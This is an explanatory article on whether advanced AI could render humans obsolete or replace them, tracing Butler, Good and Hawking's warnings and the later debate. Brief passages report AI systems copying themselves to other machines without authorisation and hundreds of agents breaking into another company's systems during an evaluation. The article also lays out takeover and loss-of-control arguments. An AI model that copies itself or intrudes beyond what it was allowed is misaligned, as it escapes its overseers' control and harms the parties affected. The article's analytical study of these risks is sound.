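# Would advanced AI make humans obsolete or lead to a successor species? Stephen Hawking's warnings and the debate since

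## What would it mean for humans to become obsolete or to have a successor?

Humans would become obsolete if machines became capable enough that the world no longer required people to run it. They would have a successor if another kind of being, either a machine or a redesigned descendant of the people alive now, replaced them as the dominant intelligence on Earth. Versions of the idea go back at least to 1863. The British physicist Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) forecast both outcomes between 1996 and his death. Participants in the debate since then have included biologists, economists, AI companies and AI successionists, who hold that machines should, or may rightly, take over from humanity.

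Some of the disagreement arises because "obsolete", "superseded" and "replaced" are vague. They can describe anything from humans living comfortably without work to human extinction, and an argument for the first outcome may not support the second.

### Four different outcomes

Humans would be obsolete if society no longer needed them for work, decisions or defence, though they might still be alive and well off. The mathematician I. J. Good (1959), a colleague of Alan Turing, sketched this condition in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He expected that once a machine could design better machines, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and then nobody would need to work.

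Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. A family dog is in roughly this position. It eats well and sees a vet but has no say in where the family lives or whether it has puppies. Disempowered people might likewise be healthier than people are today.

A third possibility is that people turn into something else. In Pierce Brown's *Red Rising* novels, genetic engineering has split humanity into castes called Colors, with Reds designed to mine and Golds designed to rule. The philosopher Brendan Shea uses the novels to test what biologists mean by a species in *Not So Human, After All?* (2016). A being that descends from humans, or was made from one, is usually called "posthuman" if its abilities lie far outside the present human range.

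Replacement is the bleakest of the four, with humans disappearing and other intelligent beings carrying on in their place. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the economists Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model in which AI systems can learn to recover from breakdowns by themselves, lose the advantage they once got from helping people, and keep multiplying while the human population falls to zero. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for a much milder idea, the view that AI will take over many human tasks without ending or fundamentally reshaping civilisation.

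None of these outcomes entails the next. A retired engineer whom no employer needs can still vote and own shares, and a whole population could in principle live that way. Amadori and colleagues find that even the adherents of the replacement doctrine who expect near-complete automation expect humans to remain in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers. Whether owners who contribute nothing could keep their property would depend on who holds power, not on automation alone. Losing control need not change people biologically, and conquered nations have gone without self-government for centuries without such a change. The risk is real, however, since breeders did reshape dogs. If people did redesign themselves, their descendants might live alongside unaltered humans, or replace them without any machine being in charge.

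Replacement by machines is the only one of the four that depends on another. It presupposes something close to obsolescence, because machines can outlast people only if they no longer need them. Lo and Zhao derive this result formally. When the AI systems in their model cannot restore themselves after a failure, a shrinking human population causes the AI population to shrink too, and AI does less harm to people. Under their assumptions, the human population then never reaches zero. If machines do become independent of people, human extinction becomes possible but not inevitable. Good made this point in 1959, when he wrote that a world without work might turn out to be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

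### What biologists mean by a species

A successor species is a kind of being, biological or artificial, that takes over from humans as the dominant intelligence. Biologists disagree about what a species is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* counts more than twenty definitions in the scientific literature. The best known comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. The textbook chapter *Species Concepts* gives it as a group of natural populations that actually or potentially interbreed and are reproductively isolated from other such groups. This isolation need not be total. Horses and donkeys mate, but they count as separate species because their offspring, mules, are sterile. Other definitions rely on a unique shared ancestry or on the ecological niche that a group occupies. The biologist Kevin de Queiroz has tried to reconcile the definitions by describing species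 as "separately evolving metapopulation lineages", meaning connected sets of populations that evolve apart from other sets. Critics answer that biologists still need the rival definitions to decide where one lineage stops and another begins.

None of these definitions is a list of traits. Mutation and random drift can remove any trait from some future member of a species, so no trait makes an organism a member. The philosopher David Hull defended the view that being part of the *Homo sapiens* lineage is both necessary and sufficient for being human. On this view, a person born without the capacity to reason is as human as anyone. Resemblance does not make something a member either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy whose best friend looks just like him but is not his brother. By the same reasoning, an AI that talked and joked exactly like a person would not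 be human.

AI systems do not interbreed, so they would not be a species by Mayr's test. This is weak evidence against an AI species, because the test also excludes asexual organisms, and asexual reproduction is the most common kind on Earth. The lineage definitions could more easily include AI. AI models copy themselves, in a loose sense, when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs. They also vary through training and compete for computing power and money. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal *PNAS* that AI systems capable of genuine Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In their institute's announcement of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), Szathmáry warned that such systems could "replace or at least dominate humans".

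The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that present AI is domesticated, not feral, and that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle and to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines without authorisation. The precautionary principle is a reason to regulate early, but it is not evidence that AI lineages already evolve by themselves, and the reply concedes that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Boudry seems to have the stronger case about present AI, but the evidence cannot settle the disagreement about the next few years.

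Even an AI lineage that evolved freely would not descend from human beings. Machines could therefore be a "successor species" only in the loose sense of taking humanity's place, as one dynasty replaces another.

A genetically altered human line could be a successor in the strict sense. It would descend from *Homo sapiens*, and under Mayr's definition it would be a new species if its members could no longer have fertile children with unaltered people, even if their abilities were ordinary. Greater intelligence or a longer life alone would not make them a separate species.

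Real cases would be messier. In *Red Rising* a Gold and a Red can have a child only with great difficulty, and Shea points out that somebody must then decide how much reproductive isolation makes them separate species. Classifying by ancestry gives different answers depending on which ancestor one starts from. Engineers could also move genes between castes, or from fish and insects into people, which complicates descent further. Shea concludes that the species concepts cannot settle whether the castes are separate species, and adds that the answer would not matter morally, since enslaving the Reds is wrong because they have interests of their own.

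### Butler, Huxley and Good

The idea that machines might succeed humanity appeared within four years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The English writer Samuel Butler obtained a copy soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He argued that machines were improving much faster than living things. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he concluded, and people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

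Butler was describing disempowerment without extinction. He expected machines to treat people kindly, as farmers treat their stock, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them. The letter ends with an abrupt, satirical call for the immediate destruction of every machine.

Lo and Zhao tested the argument about kindness and found that dependence alone does not produce it. If a helpful AI makes all of humanity better off, its unhelpful competitors benefit too, without giving anything up. In their model, helpfulness benefits an AI only as a kind of insurance. Copies of one AI system share the same software and hardware, so a single failure can disable many at once, and people may then choose to restore the systems that served them well. The insurance loses its value if people cannot tell which systems those were, or if the systems learn to restore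 themselves. These results come from a stylised model, not from real-world measurements, but they show a gap in Butler's reasoning. Butler partly saw it, and allowed that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. The self-copying that Müller and colleagues cite is a step in that direction, though the program copies itself onto an existing computer rather than building a new one.

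The other route, in which people themselves change, got its name from the biologist Julian Huxley. Transhumanism now means the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. Its main tool is enhancement, which means changing a person's genes, body or brain to raise abilities above the normal level rather than treat disease. Huxley's version was milder. His essay *Transhumanism* (1957) defines the word as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and discusses better education, a better social environment and techniques of spiritual development, but not machines. Yet it ends by predicting an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a fossil human whom anthropologists now assign to another species, *Homo erectus*. It was therefore unclear from the start how much a person could change while "remaining man".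 By 1990 the philosopher Max More was describing transhumanism as a guide towards a posthuman condition, and Huxley's condition that man remain man had largely disappeared from the idea.

In 1951, Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good's 1965 paper gave this forecast its urgency by explaining why machines might overtake humans suddenly. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) quotes the central passage of Good's paper:

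1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

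The third step follows from the first two. The fourth, an explosion, also requires improvements to keep coming at a good rate. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, capability more than doubles every eight generations and grows without limit. But if improvements get harder to find, so that each gain is half the size of the last (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines keep improving themselves forever but level off about 21 per cent above where they started. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but we can't tell from his definition which case the real world resembles.

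In the fifth step, only inventors become obsolete. Good did not argue that people would die out. According to extracts on the website organism.earth, he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000, but none did. The machine he described is close to what people now call superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. His proviso about docility is an early form of today's concern with alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or humanity intend. In 1959 he had put it more simply, saying that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

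By late 2026 the second step of Good's argument had become, at least in part, ordinary working practice. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code going into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In September OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Lo and Zhao note that in the same month OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. They also describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which some 700 agents took part in breaking into the systems of another company,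 Hugging Face, so there are real cases of what Good feared about docility too. In June the closed loop, in which each model builds the next with no people involved, was still a forecast. Estep quotes Anthropic as saying "We are not there yet", and its co-founder Jack Clark, in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), thought that AI systems could get there "in the near future".

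## What did Hawking say about humans redesigning themselves?

Hawking expected people to start rewriting their own genes, and those who did to leave everyone else behind. He set out the idea most fully in *Life in the Universe* (1996), a lecture on his website, though some of it is older. According to The Moscow Times' *Computer Virus*, he delivered one passage almost word for word at Macworld Expo, a Boston show for Apple enthusiasts. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's birthday* dates the remark to 1994.

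The lecture starts with a definition of life that could include machines. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total disorder in the universe always increases, but one body can become more ordered if the disorder of its surroundings increases by more. Living things do this by turning ordered energy, such as food or sunlight, into heat. Hawking considers something alive if it maintains its own order in this way and makes independent copies of itself. It usually needs a set of instructions and a mechanism to carry them out. In animals these are the genes and the metabolism, but neither the instructions nor the mechanism has to be biological.

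Hawking counted computer viruses as life, and added that "the only form of life we have created so far is purely destructive". A computer virus has instructions but no metabolism, so it takes over the workings of its host computer, much as a biological virus takes over a cell. Hawking answered the objection that parasites are not really alive by saying that most living things, including humans, depend on other living things to survive.

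If life is a matter of order and copying, as Hawking proposed, then it does not require DNA, and humanity's successor could be a machine as easily as an animal. The definition fails in some cases, since a sterile mule would not count as alive, but Hawking needed it only for this argument.

### Three phases of evolution

Hawking divided the history of life by how information passes from one generation to the next. For about three and a half billion years, it passed through DNA and changed only by random mutation and natural selection. What he called the Darwinian phase ended with beings who had language. In the "external transmission phase", the last ten thousand years or so, people have also handed down knowledge outside their bodies, above all in writing. In the next phase, self-designed evolution, intelligent beings rewrite their own design instead of waiting for natural selection.

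Some people would keep the word "evolution" for genes. Hawking thought this too narrow, because he believed that knowledge, and not strength or inborn intelligence, is what separates people today from cave dwellers. He supported the point with a calculation in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question:

1. Human DNA contains about three billion chemical letters, but much of the sequence is repetitive or inactive. The useful part comes to perhaps 100 million bits.
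2. A paperback novel holds about two million bits, so a human being is equivalent to 50 Mills and Boon romances.
3. The useful part of our DNA has changed by a few million bits in the several million years since our ancestors were apes. That is about one bit a year.
4. Publishers bring out about 50,000 new books in English each year, which together contain some hundred billion bits.

Hawking conceded that most of the information in books is garbage, but he still thought useful information was growing millions or even billions of times faster in books than in DNA. His estimate requires between one bit in 100,000 and one bit in 100 to be useful, which seems reasonable.

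His figure for the genome is also reasonable. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil put the genome without its repetitions at about 23 million bytes, or 184 million bits, which is smaller than Microsoft Word. However, Kurzweil noted that this small program directs the growth of a brain millions of times more complex than itself. A few changed bits of DNA can therefore affect human abilities more than a million bits of new romance novels. Hawking's numbers are good evidence that culture changes faster than genes, but they do not measure how fast human abilities grow.

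Hawking worried that knowledge now builds up on a timescale of 50 years or less, while brains evolved over hundreds of thousands of years. Reading a national library at a book a day would take about 15,000 years, so people have to specialise in ever narrower fields. Worse, they still have the aggressive instincts that once helped their ancestors take other people's food, and with modern weapons those instincts could destroy the human race. Hawking named nuclear war as the most immediate danger, and also mentioned an engineered virus and a runaway greenhouse effect. He concluded that there was no time to wait for natural evolution to make people "more intelligent, and better natured".

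### How much has human DNA changed?

Hawking claimed in the lecture that biological evolution had made no detectable change to human DNA in ten thousand years. Geneticists have since detected hundreds of changes. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for gene variants that had become steadily more or less common in a way that migration and shared ancestry could not explain. At 479 places in the genome, they estimated the probability that natural selection was responsible at more than 99 per cent.

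Some of the changes are large. The variant for blood group B rose from about zero to 10 per cent in roughly 6,000 years. Another variant rose from about zero to 20 per cent in 4,000 years, even though people with two copies are 19 times more susceptible to coeliac disease. Selection also favoured lighter skin at nine places in the genome, and probably at a tenth.

Evidence from other parts of the world is thinner. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 individuals from five regions and found 24 clear signals of selection in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas, and none in South Asia or Africa. Their method had the least power to detect selection in Africa, so the lack of signals there doesn't show that evolution stopped. Hawking could hardly have known any of this in 1996, since the first genome-wide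 scan of ancient DNA for selection appeared in 2015.

He also suggested that people today may be no more intelligent by nature than their cave-dwelling ancestors. Akbari and colleagues found that genetic variants which now predict higher scores on measures of cognitive performance have become more common. This is weak evidence that intelligence rose, because researchers measured the variants' effects in industrialised societies, and nobody knows what effects they had on Bronze Age farmers.

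So Hawking's claim was wrong, but his argument depends only on natural evolution being slow, and it is. The typical strength of selection at the 479 places was 0.86 per cent per generation. At that rate a variant takes about 250 generations, or roughly 7,000 years, to spread from 10 per cent of the gene pool to 50 per cent. A looser count by Akbari and colleagues implies more than 3,800 episodes of selection. Even at one bit each, that would be about 0.4 bits a year over ten thousand years, below Hawking's own estimate. Colbran and colleagues add that strong selection has rarely carried a variant all the way through a population. We can't rely on natural selection to make people gentler in time to prevent a nuclear war this century.

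### The "superhumans" passage

Hawking expected humans to begin redesigning themselves by correcting single-gene diseases, such as cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy. Intelligence would be much harder to change because many genes probably influence it, but he was sure that people would learn to modify both intelligence and aggression during the twenty-first century. He predicted that governments would ban engineering humans and that some people would break the law to get better memories, resistance to disease or longer lives.

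Hawking said that once "such super humans appear", there would be major political problems with the unimproved humans, who would be unable to compete. "Presumably, they will die out, or become unimportant," he said. A race of self-designing beings would take their place and improve itself at an ever-increasing rate. He gave no further argument that ordinary people would die out.

Hawking said in the lecture that if the new race reduced the risk of destroying itself, it would probably spread to other planets and stars. Bodies that depend on DNA do not live long enough for such journeys, so it would be easier to send machines that could mine a planet and build more machines. He thought these machines might eventually replace DNA-based life altogether, and that they could design themselves too. He calmly described this as one more step in the history of life.

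Hawking's prediction was at least 22 years old when it became news in October 2018, seven months after his death. The *Sunday Times* had printed an excerpt from his posthumous book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, and De Haldevang's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* treated the passage as part of his last writings. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, had reprinted it in 2009 as *Self-Designed Evolution*. The writer Sonia Arrison, a board member of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, had also shared it in *Stephen Hawking on humans redesigning themselves*, crediting it to a 2008 TED talk.

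The wording had barely changed. These are the main differences between the lecture and the corresponding chapter of the book:

| Subject | Lecture (1996) | Book (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| When people will learn to modify intelligence | "during the next century" | "during this century" |
| The human genome | A mapping project is under way | The mapping is complete, "so we can start writing in corrections" |
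| Laws against engineering humans | "will be passed" | "will probably be passed" |
| Change in human DNA over 10,000 years | "no detectable change" | "some detectable change" |
| What a human's genes are equivalent to | 50 Mills and Boon romances | 50 Harry Potter books |
| Who might redesign itself and settle other planets | "this race" | "the human race" |
| Self-designing machines | Hawking mentions them as a possible next phase | Not in this chapter |

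Most of these changes are updates, and only the one from "this race" to "the human race" affects the meaning much. In the 1996 version, the beings who settle other planets are the self-designing race that has displaced ordinary people. Humanity does the redesigning and travelling in the 2018 version, which makes the same future sound more like growth than replacement.

Newspaper readers got a different impression. Stanley-Becker (2018), in *Stephen Hawking feared race of 'superhumans' able to manipulate their own DNA*, and de Haldevang both quoted the sentence about settling other planets but left out Hawking's reason for wanting people to change, "to reduce or eliminate the risk of self-destruction", which appears in both the lecture and the book. Reisinger, in *'Self-Designed Evolution.' Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans* (2018), reported that people, "especially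 the wealthy", might create humans who were extremely intelligent "or even aggressive". But Hawking wanted less aggression, and once told The Independent that it was the human quality he would most like to wipe out. Stanley-Becker noted that the point about the wealthy came from an article the *Sunday Times* printed beside the excerpt.

### Keeping ahead of computers

In *Science in the Next Millennium*, a lecture he gave at the White House's Second Millennium Evening on 6 March 1998, Hawking predicted that people would probably be able to redesign human DNA completely within a thousand years. He doubted that bans would work. He expected governments to allow the genetic engineering of plants and animals for economic reasons, and thought someone somewhere would try it on humans unless there was a totalitarian world order.

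Hawking told the audience, "I'm not advocating human genetic engineering as a good thing". But a few sentences later he said that the human race needed, "in a way", to improve its mental and physical qualities to cope with a more complex world and with space travel. He said it also had to become more complex "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones". He thought the computers of the day were less complex than an earthworm's brain but would probably keep improving until they matched a human brain.

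In 2001, the German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking about "a new species, which shall follow mankind one day", and whether this was more likely to be intelligent robots or a genetically engineered super race. The news agency AP, in *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), reported his answer as a call for genetic engineering. According to AP, Hawking conceded that the process would be long but recommended it so that living things would "remain superior to electronic ones". Carrell's report for The Independent (2001) ran under a headline announcing that it was time for "GM people".

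Kurzweil replied within days. He wrote that engineering people through births would be "absurdly slow" because machines would pass human level before the first engineered generation grew up. Altering the genes of living adults would not help much either, he argued, because any brain that grows from DNA relies on electrochemical signals, and he put electronic circuits at 100 million times the speed of the brain's.

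Kurzweil was criticising something Hawking had apparently not said. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published Hawking's original words, which Kurzweil's website had requested from him. Hawking had raised the same objection as Kurzweil. He wrote that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but that people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of each change, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers become about 4,000 times faster in 18 years, although speed is not the same as intelligence. He urgently recommended "direct connections to the brain" so that computers would add to human intelligence.

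Angelica blamed the error on translation from English into German and back. Translation may not fully explain it, because the sentence about staying superior to electronic systems closely resembles the one from the White House. Hawking really was interested in genetic engineering, though the newspapers probably exaggerated how urgent he thought it was.

Kurzweil said the corrected answer was closer to his own thinking. He had already agreed with Hawking about brain links, though he expected them to keep people level with AI only until about mid-century. He disagreed that intelligent machines were a fate to avoid, because he saw them as the next step in the evolution of a civilisation that already combined humans and technology. Hawking saw a computer takeover as a danger, and he warned about it much more often from 2014.

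### Was he for or against it?

BioEdge's *Stephen Hawking, transhumanist* describes Hawking as a believer in transhumanism and, in its subtitle, as fearful of genetic "improvements". Both descriptions have some basis, because he held several views that are easy to confuse with one another.

Hawking was most confident in his forecast that some people would enhance themselves even if it were illegal, though predicting this did not mean he approved of it. His timing was less settled. In 1996 he was sure that people would learn to modify intelligence by 2100, but in 1998 he said that little of the increase in complexity would happen within a hundred years. The 2018 book contains both statements, and Hawking did not explain how they fit together. They are compatible if people learn how to modify intelligence long before many of them do it.

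Hawking expressed concern for unimproved people, but only briefly. In 1998 he foresaw "great social and political problems", and in the 2018 book he wrote that gene editing might cure diseases like his own but also open up "less noble possibilities". He sounded detached when he said that unimproved people would presumably die out. He proposed nothing to protect them, and in these texts he did not ask anyone to stop redesigning humans.

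Hawking, however, wanted enhancement because he believed there was no time to wait for natural evolution. That belief and his 2001 call to connect brains to computers put him closer to the transhumanists than to their critics. He also thought humanity needed better genes, though he declined to advocate genetic engineering as a good thing.

His reasoning has a gap, however. He thought humanity's survival depended on people becoming less aggressive, but the improvements he expected them to find irresistible were better memory, resistance to disease and longer life. Parents who paid for those things would not necessarily get less aggressive children. People who lived longer and remembered more but kept the same aggressive instincts would be at least as dangerous as the people they replaced, and Hawking accepted that the self-design phase might end with life destroying itself.

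## What did Hawking say about machines replacing humans?

Between May 2014 and his death in March 2018, Hawking warned about AI in about ten articles, interviews and speeches, and he gave two reasons. The first was that machines could redesign themselves quickly while people evolve slowly, so people would lose any competition with them. The second was that a very capable machine whose goals differ from ours could do enormous harm without malice.

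These reasons call for different remedies. If the problem is that people are too slow, they could try to speed themselves up by connecting their brains to computers, as Hawking recommended in 2001. If the problem is the machine's goals, faster humans would help only a little, and someone would have to give the machine the right goals.

### 2014: "couldn't compete"

Hawking's warnings began with an article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, prompted by a new Johnny Depp film. He signed it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They repeated Good's point that such machines could keep improving their own design, and imagined them outwitting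 financial markets and developing weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, but the long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

The article does not mention slow evolution or explain why a machine might be hard to control. It is also unclear how much of it Hawking wrote. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Transcendence trailer* (2014), guessed that Tegmark had written it, because it was so similar to an earlier text of Tegmark's. But Hawking reused its sentences for the rest of his life, so he evidently agreed with them.

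Hawking's most famous remark came on 2 December 2014, when he was demonstrating a new system that Intel had built to help him speak and write. The BBC asked him about the system, which used a basic form of AI to predict his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete and "would be superseded".

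Hawking said that full AI *could* end the human race, but also that once it existed, people *would* be superseded. He left open only whether anyone would build it, so his answer is less tentative than "could" suggests. "Superseded" is vaguer than "the end of the human race", because it doesn't necessarily mean extinction. Horses survived the arrival of the car, for example, though in much smaller numbers.

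He made the same argument to the Financial Times and repeated his 2001 comparison of slow genetic engineering with fast-improving computers. *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* opens with AI that "could outsmart us all" and a "near-certainty" of technological catastrophe. Hawking was describing the near-certainty of a disaster of any kind striking the Earth in the next 1,000 or 10,000 years, not of an AI disaster specifically, and the threats he listed were nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses. He also spoke warmly of the new AI system that let him speak and write twice as fast.

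### 2015: the ants and the dam

Hawking brought in goals the following May, at Zeitgeist, a Google conference outside London. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, thought of the talk as "A Brief History of Intelligence", and a matching transcript appears in *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021). The main argument runs as follows:

1. An earthworm's brain and a computer do not differ in kind.
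2. Because humans evolved from simpler animals, a human brain and an earthworm's do not differ in kind either.
3. So computers can in principle match human intelligence or exceed it.
4. Computers double their speed and memory every two years. Genetic engineering may make people cleverer too, "but not so fast".
5. So computers will probably overtake people at some point in the next 100 years, and people will then need to make sure that the computers' goals are aligned with their own.

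The second step is doubtful because gradual change can produce differences in kind, as when water cools one degree at a time and then freezes. Hawking's point about the laws of physics, which he repeated in the talk, supports the third step better. In the last two steps, slow biological evolution explains only why machines get ahead. Whether that turns out badly depends on the machines' goals.

Hawking explained the danger in October 2015 while answering questions from Reddit users, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted his answers. A teacher complained that students who had read about Hawking's views expected evil robots. Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill. Nobody involved hates ants, but the ants drown because the project's goals don't take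 them into account. Similarly, a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people might be in the way.

This example shows how an AI could harm people without hating them, but not how it would gain control over them. Another questioner, a biologist, came closer to that problem by suggesting that Hawking was treating AI as a new species competing for resources. Living things compete because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced, but an AI might have no drive to reproduce.

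Hawking agreed that people should not assume an AI would have the goals of an evolved creature. But he cited the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its final goal, since both make almost any goal easier to reach. People could then lose resources to it. This answer explains why machines might compete with people, which Hawking's earlier comments to the BBC did not. The slow pace of human evolution might explain only why people would lose.

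Hawking was more careful about dates on Reddit than he had been at Zeitgeist. He wrote that AI researchers did not agree on when human-level AI would arrive, and that people should not trust anyone who was sure it would or would not happen in their lifetime.

Answering another question, about jobs, Hawking said that if machines made everything, everyone could live in "luxurious leisure", or most people could end up miserably poor because the machines' owners had blocked redistribution. He thought the trend was towards poverty, although at Zeitgeist he had said that automation might bring "both great prosperity and equality". By December 2016, as the World Economic Forum's *This will be the impact of automation and AI on jobs* (2016) reported, he was warning that many people could lose their ability to earn a living. The obsolescence he feared here could happen even if no machine became more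 intelligent than its owner.

### 2016 to 2018: both arguments together

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the £10 million Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He listed autonomous weapons, economic disruption and "new ways for the few to oppress the many" among the dangers of AI. Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, added that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. This is a looser and arguably worse version of his worry about goals. In the story of the dam, the engineers do exactly what they set out to do, whereas a machine that develops its own will sounds like the rebellious robot that Hawking had told the teacher not to worry about.

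Hawking repeated his argument about slow evolution in April 2017, in a video address to a technology conference in Beijing. He said that humans would be superseded because they evolve slowly, and that AI might develop a will that conflicts with ours. According to the transcript, published in English and Chinese as *霍金最新演讲:让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (2017), he also recalled his remark about the end of the human race. This time he gave "the ultimate use of powerful autonomous weapons" as an example, which requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with a will. He then apologised to the audience for possibly frightening them.

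Parts of the Beijing speech closely follow the BBC's 2014 report, including some sentences that were not Hawking's. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, had told the BBC that we can't know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or "conceivably" destroy us. Hawking said almost the same thing in Beijing, and again at the Web Summit in Lisbon that November. Whoever drafted the Beijing speech probably had the BBC article to hand, so the evolutionary argument may have reappeared more because old text was reused than because Hawking had thought about it afresh.

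The table shows what he argued on each occasion.

| Date | Occasion | Slow humans cannot compete | Conflicting goals | Benefits he named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Article in The Independent | No | No, only loss of control | An end to war, disease and poverty |
| December 2014 | BBC and Financial Times interviews | Yes | No | Simple AI is already useful, including to him |
| May 2015 | Zeitgeist talk | Partly | Yes | An end to war, disease and poverty |
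| October 2015 | Reddit answers | No | Yes, with the ants | Leisure, if people share the wealth |
| October 2016 | Opening of the Leverhulme Centre | No | Yes, "a will of its own" | An end to disease and poverty, repairs to nature |
| April 2017 | Beijing speech | Yes | Yes | The same |
| November 2017 | Wired interview | Partly | No | None in the quoted passage |
| November 2017 | Lisbon speech | Not in the published quotations | Yes | The same as in 2016 |
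| October 2018 | *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* | Yes | Yes, with the ants | An end to disease and poverty, help for paralysed people |

Hawking kept the evolutionary argument after he added the one about goals. Both appear in "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?", the AI chapter of his posthumous book. The chapter, drawn largely from his earlier speeches and articles, does not connect the two. It ends with a joke in response to the suggestion that people could always pull the plug. Someone asks a computer whether there is a God, and it replies "There is now" and fuses the plug.

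### The Wired quotation and the headlines

"I fear that AI may replace humans altogether", Hawking told Wired in 2017. This is his plainest statement about replacement, and the sentences after it circulated in two versions. *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'* (Sulleyman, 2017) took the quotation from Cambridge News on 2 November. In that version, if people design computer viruses, someone will design AI that "improves and replicates itself", a new form of life that "outperforms humans". A month later, in *Stephen Hawking*, dryriver (2017), a user of the technology forum Slashdot, posted a version that says the AI "replicates itself", without mentioning improvement, and "will outperform humans".

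The change of tense hardly matters, but the missing "improves" does, because a program would have to get better, not just copy itself, to overtake people. Computer viruses, which Hawking had counted as alive in 1996, also become numerous by copying themselves. The Slashdot version does include Hawking's statement, missing from Sulleyman's, that "we need to move forward" on AI while minding its dangers.

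Some journalists left out Hawking's qualifiers, "fear" and "may". Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote in Fortune that Hawking thought robots would one day "actually replace humanity completely". Hawking did predict flatly that somebody would build an AI that outperforms people, but he only feared that it would replace them.

Press reports had also overstated what Hawking said in his Zeitgeist talk. In the transcript, computers "are likely to overtake humans", and the 2018 chapter has the same words. Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) quoted him as saying that they "will". Ubergizmo's *Stephen Hawking predicts robot apocalypse within 100 years* (2015) went further and presented his forecast about intelligence as a prediction of doom, although he had ended the talk by calling himself an optimist and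 looking forward to billions of years of life flourishing in the cosmos.

Retail Customer Experience's *Stephen Hawking claims AI will destroy humans* (2017) based its headline on the line in Hawking's Lisbon speech about being helped, sidelined or conceivably destroyed. Carpenter, who had said it first, was betting that AI would be a force for good. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization* noted that Hawking was describing "possibilities, not certainties". Lucy Ingham, who heard the speech, criticized the headlines on the same grounds. Her *Stephen Hawking* quotes him as saying that AI "can work in harmony with us" if people identify the dangers and prepare for them well in advance.

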